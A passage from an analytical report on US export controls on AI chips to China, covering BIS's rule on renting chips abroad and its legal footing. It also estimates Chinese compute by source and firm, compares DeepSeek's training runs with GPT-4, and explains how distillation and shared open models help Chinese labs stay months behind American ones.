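The large firms also have the best means of coping. The company renting out the chips can apply for a licence, so it helps to be a customer whose business justifies the legal fees. The known buyers of licensed H200s likewise included the internet groups but no start-up lab. The large firms can also move work between countries. If ByteDance reserves its exempt chips for TikTok's feed, it does not have to use other chips for that work. Alibaba could use the exemption in the same way for its shopping sites abroad. Zhipu and Moonshot have no comparable feeds, so the exemption is of little use to them.

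Leading start-ups are too big to stay under the threshold. MiniMax's training budget for the first nine months of 2025 would have been enough to rent about 10,900 H800s, or 14 times the threshold. Most of those chips may not have been abroad, but a lab that rented even a tenth of that number in one foreign data centre would exceed the threshold. Application companies, research groups and new labs with a few million dollars to spend are small enough to stay below it.

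Even small Chinese firms may find fewer data centres willing to rent to them. If BIS counts all Chinese tenants together, a small firm that shares a data centre with ByteDance is over the threshold because of the chips ByteDance rents. An operator can avoid the paperwork by refusing Chinese customers, and a start-up renting 200 chips gives it little reason not to.

The rule still does not cover chips rented inside the United States, because a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent Blackwell chips in Texas that it could no longer rent in Malaysia. If ByteDance's Oracle capacity were in the United States, the rule would not apply to it. AnJie Broad warns that other US restrictions may still apply to these customers, including sanctions and limits on support for military users. The Remote Access Security Act would cover chips in American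 data centres, which is one reason its supporters still want it.

### Had BIS already banned this?

BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and argued that the 2023 rule had always covered some renting. On BIS's reading, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that anyone who broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

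The 50 per cent test affects different firms from the 12 million threshold. If a Chinese start-up rents 200 of the 300 H100s in a new data centre, it is far below the threshold but uses two thirds of the chips, so according to BIS the seller needed a licence. A small firm is safer renting a small share of a large data centre. A cluster that a landlord built for a single internet group fails both tests.

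Lawyers at several firms doubt that the rental ban is as old as BIS claims. National Law Review mocks it as a rule that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals "significant but contestable". The plainest evidence against BIS is its 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014. In 2023 BIS also asked the public what rules cloud services might need, which would be odd if it had just banned their main use. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told operators that they need not stop using their chips. BIS can answer that the old opinions concerned cloud computing in general, and that the word "for" in the 2023 rule is broad enough to cover a data centre built to serve one Chinese tenant. That argument is reasonable for a cluster that a Chinese company paid for in advance, but much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider with many customers.

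The firms also question whether BIS has the power to make the new rule. The export control law covers goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that it once thought it needed a new law. But AnJie Broad explains that BIS wrote the rule as a condition on shipping chips, and BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them.

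That defence works best for chips that have not yet left the seller. It is weaker for chips that a company imported lawfully in 2025 and has rented to the same Chinese customer ever since, because their use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences due by February would lift. The stated penalty for not having a licence is "future export restrictions". AnJie Broad thinks BIS might go further and treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use, which could lead to fines or a place on the Entity List.

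A company that rents out chips could challenge any of this, but it would risk its supply of Nvidia chips while it did so. If its business is renting out the newest chips, losing a Chinese customer may cost it less than losing the right to buy the next generation, even if its lawyers think BIS is wrong.

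## How much computing power each kind of firm has, and what it trained

Chips rented abroad were probably the largest part of China's computing power in early 2026, according to an April estimate by ChinaTalk that added up four sources of chips. The four sources totalled 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | H100e (median) | 90 per cent interval | Basis of the estimate |
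|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | CNAS's figure for 2024, a simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Shipment figures for each maker |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | A simulation based on known foreign clusters |

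China's 1.5 million or so H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, account for nearly half of the computing power it bought lawfully. Nvidia sold China only about 116,000 H800s, which are much better for training, and Tencent, DeepSeek's parent and every other Chinese developer had to share them. Colossus 2 alone has ten times as much computing power as all those H800s.

ChinaTalk first thought that distance from China would stop labs from using rented chips for large training runs. That is doubtful, since a tenant can run the whole job inside the foreign data centre. In ChinaTalk's newer model, from *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented clusters make up about a fifth of China's total computing power in November 2026, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models.

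### Why Epoch AI's figure is smaller

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Epoch works from the makers' side. It estimates Nvidia's sales to China from revenue and chip prices, adds 10 to 20 per cent of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first controls, and assigns every Huawei Ascend to China. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese designers. Adding them back nearly closes the gap with ChinaTalk:

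- Nvidia chips bought officially since 2022, by Epoch AI's median: 400,000 H100e
- Huawei chips, by ChinaTalk's count: 700,000
- together: 1.1 million, or 5.5 per cent of the world's 20 million
- other Chinese designers: 200,000
- smuggled: 450,000 (ChinaTalk) to 660,000 (Epoch)
- rented abroad: 1 million
- total: 2.8 to 3 million

The two counts are not independent, because ChinaTalk takes many of its sales figures from Epoch.

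### Estimating the total from demand

A companion article by ChinaTalk starts from the work that China's chips have to do. Its writer, Nick Corvino, had not seen the first count. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video ranking, surveillance and other inference keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock, and then worked up to a total:

- inference chips, each busy 55 per cent of the time: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000
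- training chips: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 working hours per chip = 128,000
- both together: about 560,000
- all chips in China, if a fifth of them are in use: 560,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million

The match with the first count is weaker support than it looks, because the last step multiplies by five. Corvino thinks the share in use could be from 10 to 30 per cent, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

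He also seems to count idle time twice, since the 560,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Only about 271,000 are running at any given moment, and if those are a fifth of the fleet, the total is about 1.4 million.

His training figure, on the other hand, is probably too low. It allows 298 million H100e-hours a year for twenty developers. MiniMax alone spent enough on training in the first nine months of 2025 to rent 71 million hours at $2 each, almost a quarter of his figure for all twenty. The two errors push the total in opposite directions, so the demand-side estimate gives only a rough order of magnitude.

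The total has grown since. The Institute for Progress estimated it at 4.6 million H100e in the autumn of 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. It expected American-designed chips to make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, but it made that forecast before the November rule on renting.

### Estimates for individual firms

Nobody has published a breakdown of this total by company. Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers and no Chinese ones. For scale, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, more than all Chinese companies together had acquired through official channels.

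The closest thing to a ranking of Chinese firms uses electrical power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 buildings and put China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. The newspaper World Journal gives their research firm's figures for the largest Chinese users at the end of 2026:

| Firm | Data-centre capacity in China (gigawatts) | Leased or built |
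|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 | Almost all leased |
| Alibaba | 3.9 | Mixed, more leased |
| Tencent | 2.4 | Roughly even |
| Baidu | 1.1 | Mixed, more leased |
| Huawei | 1.0 | Almost all built |

These figures include ordinary servers and data-centre halls still waiting for chips. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, ByteDance's 5.3 gigawatts would be enough to power 3.8 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk counted for the whole country. According to World Journal, Goldman Sachs found in July that tenants were slow to fill new data-centre space, partly because imported and Chinese chips were both scarce. Goldman also estimated that Chinese chips deliver only 10 to 30 per cent as much computing power per watt as imported ones, so two firms with equal gigawatts could have very different amounts of computing power.

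A firm's spending on chips is also a poor guide to its computing power. ByteDance reportedly spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion yuan in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion*. If it spent all the 2025 money on H20s at $12,000 to $16,000 each, it bought the equivalent of 110,000 to 150,000 H100s. If it spent it all on Blackwells for use abroad, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it bought the equivalent of 700,000 to 900,000. ByteDance probably bought some of each, but nobody outside the company knows the proportions.

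The best available figures for AI chips are these:

| Firm | H100e | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 84,000 to 168,000 | Zhenwu chips shipped by May 2026, some to other companies; Nvidia and rented chips are extra |
| Huawei | 81,000 | One data centre in Inner Mongolia |
| DeepSeek | 20,000 | All its chips, according to an unverified leak in May 2026 |
| Zhipu | about 20,000 | What its estimated computing bill for early 2025 would rent at $2 an hour |
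| MiniMax | about 14,000 | What its computing bill for January to September 2025 would rent at $2 an hour |

No usable estimate exists for ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or StepFun. Even without counting Alibaba's Nvidia and rented chips, the figures suggest that an internet group has at least five to ten times as much computing power as a leading start-up. The start-ups are even further behind American labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI.

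### The largest known training runs

Among these firms, only DeepSeek's recent large training runs can be estimated with any confidence. The V4 figures below are calculated from Unemployment Labs' estimates of the chips and time used, assuming the chips ran at 35 per cent of peak speed, as in V3's training.

| Model | Operations in the final run |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ |
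| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023), for comparison | about 2 × 10²⁵ |

By these estimates, V4-Pro took somewhat less computation than OpenAI had used three years earlier. It used 4,600 to 5,750 H100e, about a quarter of DeepSeek's reported stock and 0.2 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could each have supplied that many chips.

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot do not appear to have published comparable figures for their current flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has done a much larger training run.

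The final training run is also a small part of what a firm spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and that the same is true at other labs. It has made the same kind of comparison for MiniMax and Zhipu, matching a year of their spending with the models they released about a quarter later. A firm with ten times the chips can try ten times as many ideas before committing to one, and this probably matters more than the size of its largest possible run.

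Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba, and found that large and small Chinese firms still relied on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives. The advertisements list the skills a company wants, so they are good evidence about its software but don't show how many chips it has.

### How the models rank

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from several tests into one index. In late November 2026 the highest Chinese score on it was 47, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Moonshot, a start-up then less than four years old that rents its chips, scored at least as high as Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan, ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM. Some of its Chinese competitors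 have hundreds of thousands of H100e.

A firm's rank in chips matches its rank in users much better than its rank on the index. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and they call ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator available. ByteDance needs a great many chips to provide both, but the index counts neither.

At the country level, more chips do go with better models. American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by only four months since January 2026, also according to Epoch AI. Many of those open models are Chinese, but the four-month gap is between open and closed models,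 so it should not replace the seven-month gap between Chinese and American ones.

Other estimates of the Chinese lag fall in the same range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Ahmed reports that the lag could grow to nine months.

### A sixteenfold deficit and a lag of half a year

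The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, according to ServerNews. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If models improved only as fast as their developers' computing power grew, a 16-fold deficit would put China about two years behind. China's lag of about half a year looks surprisingly small by comparison.

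ChinaTalk attributes much of the difference to what it calls drafting, a term for how a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A lab a few months behind can copy methods that American labs have proved, buy the same training exercises more cheaply, and train on American models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. On these very rough numbers, following saves about seven months, and the other ten or so months come from factors such as the Chinese labs' own efficiency.

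Chinese researchers were less hopeful about the gap at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that serving customers took up most of his company's computing power, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into next-generation research. He thought even a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years was optimistic.

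Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap might be widening despite the excitement about Chinese open models. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He said the outcome would depend on whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines, whether demand from businesses grew stronger, and whether researchers were willing to take risks.

Lin's remark is the most useful of these for comparing firms, because he worked for one of the best-supplied companies in China and still felt short of chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which would leave it about 870,000 H100e for research. Even if Corvino's figure of 128,000 H100e for all training in China is much too low, OpenAI would have several times as much for research alone.

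### Why a start-up can outrank an internet group

Chinese labs publish their best models, so other labs can build on them. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays claims from people in the industry that Moonshot built Kimi 2.5 on the basic design of DeepSeek's V3, and Zhipu built GLM 5 on V3.2. The newsletter says it has not verified them. One person said some in their organisation believed that months of experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. If this is common, DeepSeek's computing power indirectly helps every lab in China, especially the smallest.

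Distillation also helps labs of any size, and it has become more valuable as American developers have changed their training methods. They now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the successful ones. A lab that trains on another model's finished answers skips most of the failed attempts. In one published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

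Developers often distil their own models, or other developers' models with permission. American complaints concern what CNAS (2026) calls adversarial distillation, which is large-scale extraction through unauthorised access for the benefit of a foreign adversary. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

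Saif Khan estimates that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in presenting distillation as decisive, and neither the message counts nor the documents show how much it improved any one model. Anthropic's new defences may provide a test. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it doubts they will last. If Chinese labs relied mainly on distillation to keep up, the lag should grow in 2027, and start-ups should lose more ground than the internet groups, which have more chips for doing their own reinforcement learning. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue for separating what Chinese labs could do alone from what they get from America, because the measured lag mixes the two.

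Engineering skill is the hardest of these to measure. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin. But the internet groups recruit from the same pool as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the overall supply of talent cannot explain why a small lab ranks first. Concentration might explain it, since Moonshot has one main family of models to improve, while Tencent divides its chips among advertising, WeChat, cloud customers and Hunyuan.

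Moonshot's lead on one index in one month could also be partly luck, since Chinese labs release new versions every few months and the rankings change often. The finding that the start-ups compete with companies that have several times their computing power is more reliable.

### What studies of the controls have measured

No published study appears to have measured how the chip controls changed spending, research or market share at large Chinese AI companies compared with small ones. The closest analyses cover the whole industry. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, cites a Brookings commentary arguing that export restrictions and scarce finance led Chinese developers to focus on efficient computation and gaining users. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it is not based on firm-level data. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's AI capital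 spending will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and estimates the buildout at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, but it does not separate the effect of the controls from that of weaker finance.

A proper study would be difficult. The first controls came in October 2022, less than two months before the launch of ChatGPT led companies everywhere to spend more on AI, so a simple comparison of spending before and after the controls would mostly reflect ChatGPT's effect. ByteDance and most of the start-ups published no accounts in those years. Researchers could compare firms that bought H800s in 2023 with similar firms that did not, but few companies are large enough to include and most have never said what they bought. Comparing Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, with MiniMax, which is not, would be cleaner, but there would be only one firm on each side.
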